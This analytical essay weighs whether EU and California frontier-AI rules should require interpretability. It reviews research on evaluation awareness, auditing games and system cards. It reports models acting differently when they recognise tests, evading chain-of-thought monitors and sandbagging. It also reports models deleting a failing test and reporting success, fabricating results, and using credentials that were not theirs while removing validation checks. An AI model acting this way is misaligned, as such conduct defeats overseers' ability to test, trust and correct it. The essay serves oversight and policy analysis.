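The best-known statement that interpretability was too immature for regulation came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thought the practice of thoroughly examining a model's internals, which he calls an "AI MRI" by analogy with a medical scan, was so undeveloped that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". The discussion under *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* quotes this passage.

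Amodei proposed that governments require companies to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which were behaving more responsibly. He expected this to produce what he called a "race to the top".

Amodei's essay supports the decision not to impose a mandate, but it cannot have influenced the first three drafts of the Code, because it appeared after the third. The drafters could have read it before they finished in July, though they have not said whether it influenced them. Amodei also had a stake in the question, because Anthropic does a good deal of interpretability research. Disclosing that work would have been easy for the company and would probably have made it look good compared with other developers.

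Neither law adopted the milder rule he proposed. The Code and SB 53 do not require a company to state whether it uses interpretability, so a company that doesn't use it can leave the subject out of its reports.

In the forum exchange, Ariel's second reason was that interpretability techniques were not yet good enough to be mandatory for reducing systemic risks. The post's author, who had complained about the omission, later cited Amodei's passage and agreed that, for the time being, even a duty to disclose interpretability methods would not be very useful in an outcome-based Code. They hoped it would become possible soon.

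That argument was reasonable in 2025. Without an agreed measure of understanding, the AI Office would have had no accepted way to choose between two companies' conflicting explanations of the same model behaviour.

But testing methods were immature too, and the drafters still required testing. The company submission on the third draft called evaluation science "nascent" and said that there were few expert outside assessors and that criteria for valid outside tests were still being developed. The drafters required state-of-the-art evaluations, and normally outside evaluators as well. To address the methods' weaknesses, they added standards for accuracy and reproducibility and a safety margin for error.

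The drafters also named other immature methods as examples. The list of evaluation methods has included model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a fault, since at least the second draft, although researchers were still working out how closely such faults resemble those that arise by themselves. The safeguards for signatories to consider include "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", which nobody had produced for a frontier language model. The final text added ways to make chain-of-thought reasoning transparent and labelled them "emerging". A company can ignore any of these without breaching the Code, so adding interpretability to either list would have placed little burden on companies.

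The immaturity of interpretability therefore explains why the drafters did not require it, but not why they did not mention it. Several explanations for the omission are possible, but none is documented.

The simplest explanation is that nobody weighed the lists entry by entry. They are illustrative, and drafters working quickly would have written down the methods they knew best. Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper proposing mathematical guarantees of the kind that appear in the list. That may be partly why the list includes them, and a group with more interpretability researchers might have produced a different list. But this is a guess about how committees work, and Bengio knows about interpretability research.

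The drafters may also have thought they didn't need to name interpretability, because the clause on access to activations and gradients left enough room for any company or outside evaluator that wanted to use it.

The drafters may equally have worried that an example would turn into a requirement. If the Code named interpretability and a company did not use it, the AI Office could ask why. A drafter who thought the techniques unreliable might not have wanted companies to have to answer that question. But the same objection applies to quantitative guarantees, which the drafters did name.

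### What companies asked for

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that monitor lobbying, accused large technology companies of trying to weaken the Code. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, they concluded that the companies had "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process". The chairs held workshops specifically for model developers. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they also planned to invite civil society organisations and companies that build on the models to further workshops.

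Two submissions in the German parliament's register of lobbyists show in detail what one company wanted. They name no author but are probably Microsoft's. Lobbyregister (2025) lists them under a single project in a record stamped 24 September 2025 at 14:59:27. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) for Microsoft Deutschland, the company's German subsidiary, stopped being the current version at the same second, which is strong circumstantial evidence that the submissions are Microsoft's.

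The earlier submission, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models. It said this went far beyond current norms, under which selected assessors follow strict security and confidentiality rules. The company suggested that developers could rely on outside research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws). It also argued that fixed percentages of engineering hours would lock in current approaches to risk assessment when the Code should encourage new ones.

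The later submission proposed replacing the third draft's emphasis on white- and grey-box access for evaluators with more flexible forms of collaboration. It also proposed that outside assessment be voluntary and that formal qualifications for evaluators, such as a PhD, be optional until verifiable standards existed.

The drafters made some of the changes the company wanted. They dropped the percentage targets in the third draft. Assessments of a company's Framework, which the second draft required every six months, became annual unless something changes. The final text still mentions a PhD, but only as one of three indicative qualifications. The drafters largely kept their requirements on access to models. The final text still includes access to activations and gradients, and it still normally requires outside evaluators.

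Neither submission mentions interpretability, so on the evidence of these two documents, industry pressure is a poor explanation for its absence. The company objected to who would see inside its models and how many hours it would have to spend because the drafts made specific proposals on both. The drafts did not propose interpretability as a method. Other companies may have raised the subject in workshops or in the hundreds of survey responses.

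Pressure may have worked less directly, since drafters who are being pressed to cut duties are unlikely to look for new ones. Twelve digital trade associations wanted less reporting and called the third draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. After publication, Bitkom (2025), a German digital trade association, found the Code simpler than the early drafts and closer to the Act's text. A representative of the software industry group BSA welcomed its "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act" (BSA, 2025). These comments are consistent with a late effort to trim the text, but they do not show that it removed anything about how models work inside.

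The arguments about security and secrecy are also limited, because they apply mainly when outsiders examine a model or a company publishes its findings. Wider access to a model's weights creates more opportunities for theft, and the drafters recognised this when they told companies to weigh security against access. In the opening consultation, the trade association SIIA warned that rigid transparency rules might expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. These are much weaker objections to a rule that requires a company's own researchers, who already work with the weights, to examine the model and report to the AI Office in confidence.

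The drafters' notes contain a better objection to such a rule. The first draft required the Model Report to match the documents a company used internally when it decided to release a model. Some respondents warned that legal departments might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The drafters removed the requirement and cited this possible harm in the second draft. A closely related duty, to report everything found in a model's internals, could have the same effect, giving companies another reason to avoid training a probe that might produce a worrying result. The drafters have not said that this concern affected their thinking on interpretability.

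### California's choice of disclosure

California legislators first tried a stricter law. In August 2024 they passed SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut a model down, take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

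Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He argued that any rules should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

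The veto is weak evidence about views on interpretability, because SB 1047 did not require it. A developer could have complied by testing its models, controlling access to them and building a way to switch them off. The veto did make the next bill more cautious. Newsom turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

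The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended public disclosure by developers, third-party assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It argued that disclosure should come first because policymakers need better evidence about the risks and companies' practices before they can write good detailed rules. In SB 53's findings, the legislature credited the group with recommending sound principles, and the law follows most of its advice. The main exception is third-party assessment, which SB 53 leaves optional.

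This is the best-documented reason behind either law, and it explains why SB 53 contains so few duties about the models themselves. If legislators thought they knew too little to set standards for testing, they were very unlikely to set one for understanding. But SB 53 could still have required disclosure about interpretability. Requiring companies to describe in their frameworks how they use evidence from a model's internals would have put Amodei's proposal into effect without obliging anyone to do the research. It would also have produced the kind of evidence that the expert group wanted.

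SB 53 may leave out interpretability simply because its list of subjects for the framework names no techniques for assessing a model, not even red-teaming or benchmarks. The EU's drafters named eight evaluation methods and eight kinds of safeguard, so their omission of interpretability is harder to explain.

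## What behavioural tests leave unsettled, and what inspecting internals has added

The EU's Code and SB 53 both assume that a model will behave after release much as it did when its developer assessed it. This is usually a safe assumption in engineering, since a car's brakes work the same whether or not an inspector is present. A language model, however, receives a test as text, which often contains signs that it is a test, such as an implausible company name. The model computes its answer from its whole input, so those signs can affect the answer.

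Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, and the term does not imply consciousness. A model may label a conversation as a test when asked or mention a test in its written reasoning, or its activations may differ reliably between tests and real conversations. None of this invalidates a test unless the model also behaves differently as a result.

Training could produce that difference without anyone intending it. Developers train models partly on artificial tasks that a program grades. If the grader penalises reckless actions, the model may learn to act more cautiously in settings that look artificial than elsewhere.

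This would limit the earlier result from a simulated company network, where 500 clean runs put the rate of tampering below 0.6%. Another 5,000 would lower that bound to about 0.05%, but only for simulations of that kind. The bound would not cover a real network if the model behaves differently there.

### How well models recognise a test

According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use, in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine models which ones came from tests. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models acting as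 agents.

Li and colleagues, from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether someone would use the output or score it. They chose each model's questions to bring out as much of its ability as possible. Scores for the 12 models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three companies' families of closed models, the newest scored highest. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found the ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

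These scores measure what a model can do when asked, which is probably more than it does unprompted. The real transcripts also came from public collections that may not resemble any company's traffic. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in scores came from which model had written the transcript, because every judge rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. They concluded that studying activations would be the best complement to asking, since it does not put the idea of a test into the input, but outsiders cannot study the activations of closed models.

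Some models mention tests without being asked. In 2025 the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs designed to elicit scheming (covertly pursuing a goal). The model often identified the test's exact purpose, according to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

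If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. In every model, the probe could separate benchmark questions from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark, three times each, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness that it was being tested.

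An AUROC of 0.7 is modest, and some of the separation may reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and casual chat. Heidari and colleagues also found almost no relation between a prompt's probe score and whether the answer mentioned a test. But when they shifted the activations of four of the models towards the test-like side, their answers mentioned tests more, so the pattern does influence what the models write.

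Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which evaluation awareness led an independent evaluator to decline to assess a frontier model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Under the EU's Code, a developer in that position could appoint an outside evaluator as required and still have no independent finding.

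### When recognition changes behaviour

Researchers at TCS Research and KIIT Bhubaneswar gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required them to set aside some value, such as sympathy. They told the models in one condition that someone might monitor the answers, and in another that nobody would. According to Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, the gap in rule-following between the two conditions ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, averaged over 32 values. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they could not fully separate the effects of value and wording. Most of the models were also small or old by 2026 standards.

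A more recent study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), gave Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task that offers an obvious chance to cheat. The model, which Anthropic released in November 2026, took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt opened with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the same sentence only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%.

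The post describes a few days' work on one environment, and its author calls it very tentative. The added sentence might act as a hint about what the user wants as well as a warning that someone is watching. Even so, an assessor who tested only with that sentence would have understated the cheating rate nearly fivefold.

OpenAI found a difference in the other direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November. They used a safety test to measure whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 points.

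The models' written reasoning suggests why. It mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions. The purpose a model inferred for the test seems to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it identified the aim as resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because they treated the genuine warning as part of an attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

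Recognising a test can make a model look better or worse, so a regulator cannot correct for it by adjusting scores by a standard amount. The right adjustment would depend on the model, the test and what the model inferred about the test. Comparing test results with behaviour in real use, as the OpenAI study did, is a good behavioural remedy, but it requires a model that people are already using, and both laws call for the assessment to be finished before release. OpenAI also says that models can recognise simulations built from real conversations when the simulated tools return inconsistent results.

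### A test that stopped a release

Behavioural tests can still be enough to stop a dangerous release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Reuters report citing the *Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI could make the decision without explaining the model's behaviour, and no law required it to do so.

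The best recent argument against requiring developers to understand how their models work is that a developer that sees its model overstep can delay the release before anyone has worked out the cause. OpenAI uses AI agents with large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that during these audits, models used credentials that were not theirs, removed validation checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records.

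The argument covers cases in which a model misbehaves where testers can see it. A failed test gives a cautious company reason to wait, even if the test exaggerates the problem. A passed test is much less informative if the model may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI reported in its system card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also reported that the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean that alignment has got worse. The scores alone can't settle that, because they could be the same whether the model was equally safe or less safe but better at recognising tests.

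### Looking for an objective that someone planted

To find out whether inspecting a model's internals can reveal what tests miss, researchers need a model with a known flaw. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a flaw, and other groups try to find it without knowing what it is.

The best-known example is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic. They trained a model to have a hidden objective, meaning a goal that its ordinary outputs do not reveal. The goal was to do whatever reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, would rate highly, even where the graders were wrong. The researchers had taught it, for example, that these graders give higher ratings to recipes containing chocolate. To check that the objective was general, they showed that the model also exploited supposed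 grader biases that it had not been rewarded for exploiting.

Four teams then had up to three days to investigate. The three that could use the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, and it did not find the objective. The successful teams combined sparse autoencoders with behavioural attacks and searches of the training data.

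Three of the four teams succeeded, a catch rate of 75%, but all four investigated the same model. The game also did not isolate the contribution of the weights, because every team that had them also had the training data, which contained documents about the graders' preferences. A regulator relying on this result would have as much reason to request access to training data as to activations.

Later games gave less encouraging results. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave the same problem to an AI agent equipped with interpretability and data-analysis tools. A single investigation found the objective about 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised the rate to 42%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditing agent on 56 models trained with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The agent did best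 with tools that used only the models' inputs and outputs. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but tools that worked well on their own often did not improve the agent's results.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether auditors could detect models that deliberately underperform, or sandbag. One group prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and the auditors could not reliably tell which. Probes on the models' activations looked promising at first but proved unreliable. Further training on the task restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

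The method that worked best was a form of elicitation, which the Code already lists. That result weakens the case for a general duty to use probes to meet the Code's requirement to minimise deception during tests. The case for studying internals is stronger where no one knows which task to train on, as with an objective that could affect many kinds of behaviour.

In all these games, researchers planted the flaws, and the auditors usually knew there was something to find. An objective that arises in ordinary training may leave different traces, and its auditors would not know whether it existed. Nobody knows how closely the catch rates for planted flaws apply to natural ones.

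### Measuring and suppressing recognition inside a model

Evaluation awareness can be studied in models that nobody has deliberately damaged, as Anthropic has done for several releases. In 2025, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* included sections on probing and suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. The most detailed results published since then are in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released only to selected partners.

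Anthropic used a tool called an activation verbaliser, which turns a model's activations at one point in a text into a short description in words. It applied the tool to transcripts from its automated audits, in which another model plays out scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour, and looked for descriptions suggesting that the audited model recognised it was being tested, such as "a simulated safety evaluation". After Anthropic removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing, 83.0% of the model's remaining turns showed no awareness of being tested, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, mostly without any mention of it in the text. Anthropic also examined about 2,700 turns from real programming sessions inside the company and found signs of awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%.

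The rate depends heavily on the unit counted. Some unspoken evaluation awareness appeared in 28.7% of separate conversations and in most full investigations, which can include many conversations, although Anthropic notes that some investigations ended with a more open discussion of the evaluation. A company required to report "the rate of evaluation awareness" could defend any of these figures.

In one audit, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, but the verbaliser's descriptions of its internal activity referred to a safety evaluation. A behavioural test would count this as a correct refusal, but the descriptions give reason to ask whether the model would also refuse a request that looked real.

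Anthropic tried to answer that kind of question by experiment. Researchers recorded the model's activations on pairs of similar prompts, one describing an agent that recognises a test and one describing an agent that does not. The difference gave them a direction in the activations, and they subtracted a small amount of it while the model went through the audits. They did the same with directions for monitoring and for behaving differently when observed. For comparison, they used directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety.

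Suppressing the test-related directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced mentions of testing. Cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model increased most. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The altered model still misbehaved less than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of the model, with slightly different scenarios from its main audit.

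This is more useful to a regulator than the rate of awareness because it gives a rough idea of how much a favourable result depends on the model recognising the test, which the audit score alone cannot show. In this case the dependence was real but fairly small.

The result has another possible explanation. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's discussion of a similar finding for the earlier model. A request to buy uranium through a chatbot looks both staged and harmful, so recognising the staging may be part of how a model recognises misuse, and might help it do so in real cases too. If so, suppressing that recognition makes the model worse at spotting misuse rather than revealing its ordinary behaviour. thezvi comments that this should not be hard to test. Researchers could, for example, repeat the experiment on harmful requests taken from real use, where little looks staged.

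Inspecting internals can also show more about individual actions. In training, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to make five failing software tests pass without modifying the test files. When its change broke another test, the model deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. In its written reasoning, the model called the file a redundant old version, but the verbaliser's descriptions at that point referred to concern about a penalty for deleting tests.

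The engineer in the California example was in a similar position, with a deleted line and a false report but no way to tell concealment from carelessness. The readout makes carelessness a less likely explanation, but it does not prove concealment, because Anthropic did not test whether the apparent concern about grading affected what the model did. A later model, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user. Anthropic similarly wrote in that model's system card that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

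### The newest system cards

By September 2026 Anthropic was using an AI investigator to look for mismatches between a model's internals and its written output. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, the investigator could consult a natural language autoencoder, another tool that translates activations into words. In one case the model wrote that its new strategy for a computer game had won decisively in its runs, though it had no way to run code. The autoencoder's readouts described the claim as an account of an invented experiment.

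An ordinary reviewer could have caught that fabrication, because no code had run. The readout adds evidence that the model was not simply mistaken about what had happened in the session. Other findings are harder to get from behaviour alone. In some transcripts the model complied with a request it should have refused, while the readouts indicated that it represented the setting as fake and the request as a test of refusal. A behavioural evaluator would count that as a dangerous failure, although the same model might refuse a real user. In other transcripts the readouts indicated that the model represented the situation as a test, and it behaved well anyway.

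Anthropic concluded that these patterns resembled those in earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment. But the investigator mostly read transcripts from an early version of the model, and only those that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Though sensible for investigating known problems, this method cannot show how common such problems are, and it would miss an objective that never produced a suspicious transcript.

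To check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, on dangerous tasks, Anthropic had a grader model read 800 sampled transcripts, 500 from biological and chemical tests and 300 from cyber tests. The grader found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results. The check used no evidence from activations, and Anthropic acknowledged in the same card that a sufficiently clever model might fool its assessments. A company could read every model's transcripts this way and still learn little about a model that underperforms without leaving signs in its text.

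In November, Anthropic reported a higher measure of test awareness for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts link awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counted single turns and did not require that awareness affect the model's choices.

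As cheema points out, the score does not measure whether awareness made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much. The 43% could mostly be cases where the model behaved more carefully than it otherwise would have, or cases where it took risks because the setting seemed fake. Readers of the card need this information to judge whether the audit makes the model look better than it is. The suppression experiment on Mythos Preview provided some of it, so it is feasible to provide.

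Using related models as judges is another weakness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on an earlier card, objects that the evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they evaluated, so agreement between them may reflect shared assumptions. The Mythos 5.1 investigation has the same problem, since its investigator was also a Claude model. Anthropic had people review the findings, which helps with false alarms but not with anything the investigator overlooked.

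### What current methods miss

Activation readouts describe a model's internal state at selected points in its computation. Fully explaining the model's behaviour would require knowing the steps that connect its input to its output, which researchers can recover only in part.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied an ambitious method called circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation and graphed how its features influenced one another. This gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so an audit that depended on the method would lack a satisfactory explanation for about three prompts in four. Even the successful graphs covered only part of the computation, and understanding one could take hours for a prompt of a few dozen words.

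Sparse autoencoders also lose information. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a very large one, with 16 million features, that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. When the researchers passed GPT-4's activations through it, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the compute. An auditor who searches the autoencoder's features will not find a hidden objective that depends on the lost information.

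In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools for detecting harmful intent in users' requests (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, 2025). A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the model's activations with a threshold, was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests absent from its training data. Probes limited to about 20 of the autoencoder's features fitted the training data but did worse on new kinds of requests. The team afterwards gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

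This result counts against sparse autoencoders but not against white-box access, because a linear probe also needs activations. However, the most accurate evidence from internals may explain the least. A probe can flag a harmful request without showing which features of the request mattered or how they led to the model's answer. The probe would be the better evidence under a law that required reliable detection, but a law that required an explanation would favour a method that detects less reliably.

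Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that finding a deceptive pattern is much easier than proving that none exists. Current tools leave part of the computation unexplained, a model can spread a concept over many features, and researchers studying a real model have no known correct answers to check their findings against. He thinks behavioural methods have serious weaknesses too, and that interpretability should be one imperfect safeguard among several.

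A persuasive explanation can also be wrong. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) supports using interpretability in audits but warns of "explanation theater", compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny. It also cites research suggesting that several explanations can fit the same behaviour. Experiments such as suppression help researchers choose between them, because an explanation should predict the effect of changing the relevant activations.

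Some of this has changed since 2025. When Mythos Preview deleted the test file, sparse autoencoder features suggested something like deliberate rule-breaking but nothing about graders, while the activation verbaliser pointed to a grader at about a tenth of the positions in the text. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suspected that its autoencoders were too small to have learned the feature. Unlike circuit tracing, plain-language readouts are also quick enough to use on many transcripts before a release. Researchers' aims have also shifted. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his colleagues moved away from fully reverse-engineering models and towards partial methods whose usefulness they can measure on specific safety problems.

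The newer tools have not removed Nanda's objection. A verbaliser's description is itself generated text, and it can be fluent but wrong. Anthropic compared its verbaliser with a probe for evaluation awareness and found only a weak correlation. The four examples it presented in detail were ones where both methods gave a clear signal. That is a reasonable way to choose trustworthy examples, but it doesn't show which tool was right when they disagreed. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cited company projections that researchers might need five to ten years to understand models' internals reliably.

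### What a clean audit is worth

The value of an audit that finds nothing depends mainly on how often it would have found a problem if there were one. Suppose 5% of models have a hidden objective, though nobody knows the true figure. Among 2,000 models, 100 would have one and 1,900 would not. Suppose also that an audit catches 75% of hidden objectives and wrongly flags 5% of models without one.

The audit detects 75 of the 100 models with a hidden objective and misses 25. It wrongly flags 95 of the other 1,900 and clears 1,805. So 25 of the 1,830 models with a clean result have a hidden objective. A clean result lowers the chance that a model has one from 5% to about 1.4%.

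If the audit catches only 25% of hidden objectives, it misses 75 models that have one, and 1,880 models, including those 75, get a clean result. The chance that a model with a clean result has a hidden objective is then about 4%, hardly lower than before the audit. The two audit reports could look the same, with the same number of tools, staff hours and pages.

The general rule is easiest to write with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. If c is the share of hidden objectives that the audit catches and f is the share of sound models that it wrongly flags, then

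odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − f).

The odds before either audit are 1 to 19. The multiplier is 0.25 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.26, for the better audit and 0.75 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.79, for the worse one. The table uses the same 5% starting chance and 5% rate of false flags to apply the rule to several catch rates, including the 13% and 42% that Anthropic's auditing agents achieved in the game with a single planted objective.

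| Share of hidden objectives the audit catches | Chance of one after a clean result | Chance of one after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.6% | 12% |
| 25% | 4.0% | 21% |
| 42% | 3.1% | 31% |
| 75% | 1.4% | 44% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 50% |

The last column matters to companies because even an audit that catches 95% of hidden objectives would be wrong about half of the models it flags, since sound models are so much more common in this example. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate further but poor grounds for an automatic ban.

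A law that relied on audits would therefore need the miss rate, 1 − c, as well as the result, but the published evidence for that rate is thin. Three successes from four teams gives a 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate of about 19% to 99%. Under the same assumptions as before, the chance that a model has a hidden objective after a clean result could then be anywhere from about 4.3% to less than 0.1%. The game also included no models without a hidden objective, so it could not measure false flags. The sandbagging game did include honest models, so it is better designed for measuring them, but it had only five models.

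Repeating an audit helps if the repetitions fail for different reasons. Two independent audits that each catch 75% of hidden objectives and wrongly flag 5% of models without one would lower the chance of a hidden objective from 5% to about 0.4% if both found nothing. Audits that depend on the same readout tool, or on judges from the same family of models, will tend to miss the same objectives. In the extreme case, where the second audit misses everything the first missed, a second clean result leaves the chance at about 1.4%.

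## What a requirement to understand internals would demand

A law requiring evidence from a model's internals could demand very little or more than anyone can now provide. A light rule would have developers report any interpretability work they had done. Stricter rules would make them give outside evaluators access to the model's internals, or require an audit with a measured miss rate. The strictest would forbid a release until the developer could explain how the model's dangerous behaviour arises, or what prevents it. Most published proposals concern outside access, and the most detailed plan for obtaining such explanations is a voluntary pilot.

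### Disclosing what the developer found

A disclosure rule could fit in one sentence:

> Before releasing a model, the developer shall report which methods it used to study the model's internal computation, which version of the model and which risks it studied with them, and what it found. If it used no such methods, it shall state that.

This is close to what Dario Amodei proposed in 2025, except that a developer that had done nothing would have to write "none" instead of omitting the subject.

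A company that already studies its models would have little work to do. It would give the answer to the AI Office as part of the Model Report, and Californians could read it in the transparency report. Any company could comply today, because it could lawfully answer "none".

Checking the answer is harder. A regulator can compare it with the company's records, but nobody outside can repeat the work without access to the model. Outsiders can still examine the reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, did this with the risk report Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the weight Anthropic had placed on a survey of model use, given its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR could find this weakness because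 Anthropic had written out its argument instead of only listing its methods.

The most likely failure is compliance only on paper. A company could fill thirty pages with striking features its researchers found and never mention a result that could have delayed the release. Drafters could reduce the problem by requiring each entry to state how many transcripts the researchers examined, how they chose them, what they expected to see in an unsafe model, and what the company would have done if they had seen it. Each entry would also have to give the unit for any rate, because a rate per turn and a rate per conversation can differ widely. Even with these requirements, a company could do poor work and describe it accurately.

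A regulator also could not tell from disclosure which company understands its models best. The memo from the Federation of American Scientists supports disclosure but says it would probably not be enough to rank developers' efforts. It suggests that NIST could start work on standard measures, though it says this may be premature.

### Letting outsiders look inside

An access rule would give somebody else the chance to look:

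> For at least 20 working days before release, the developer shall give an evaluator from the regulator's list the same access to the model's activations, gradients and chains of thought as its own safety staff have.

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in a 2024 paper, which argued that black-box access (to inputs and outputs only) is insufficient for rigorous audits. Later work is more specific about what evaluators need. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's model o3. When researchers deleted the parts of the model's written reasoning that mentioned a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary access doesn't allow this experiment because it requires editing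 the model's reasoning as it works.

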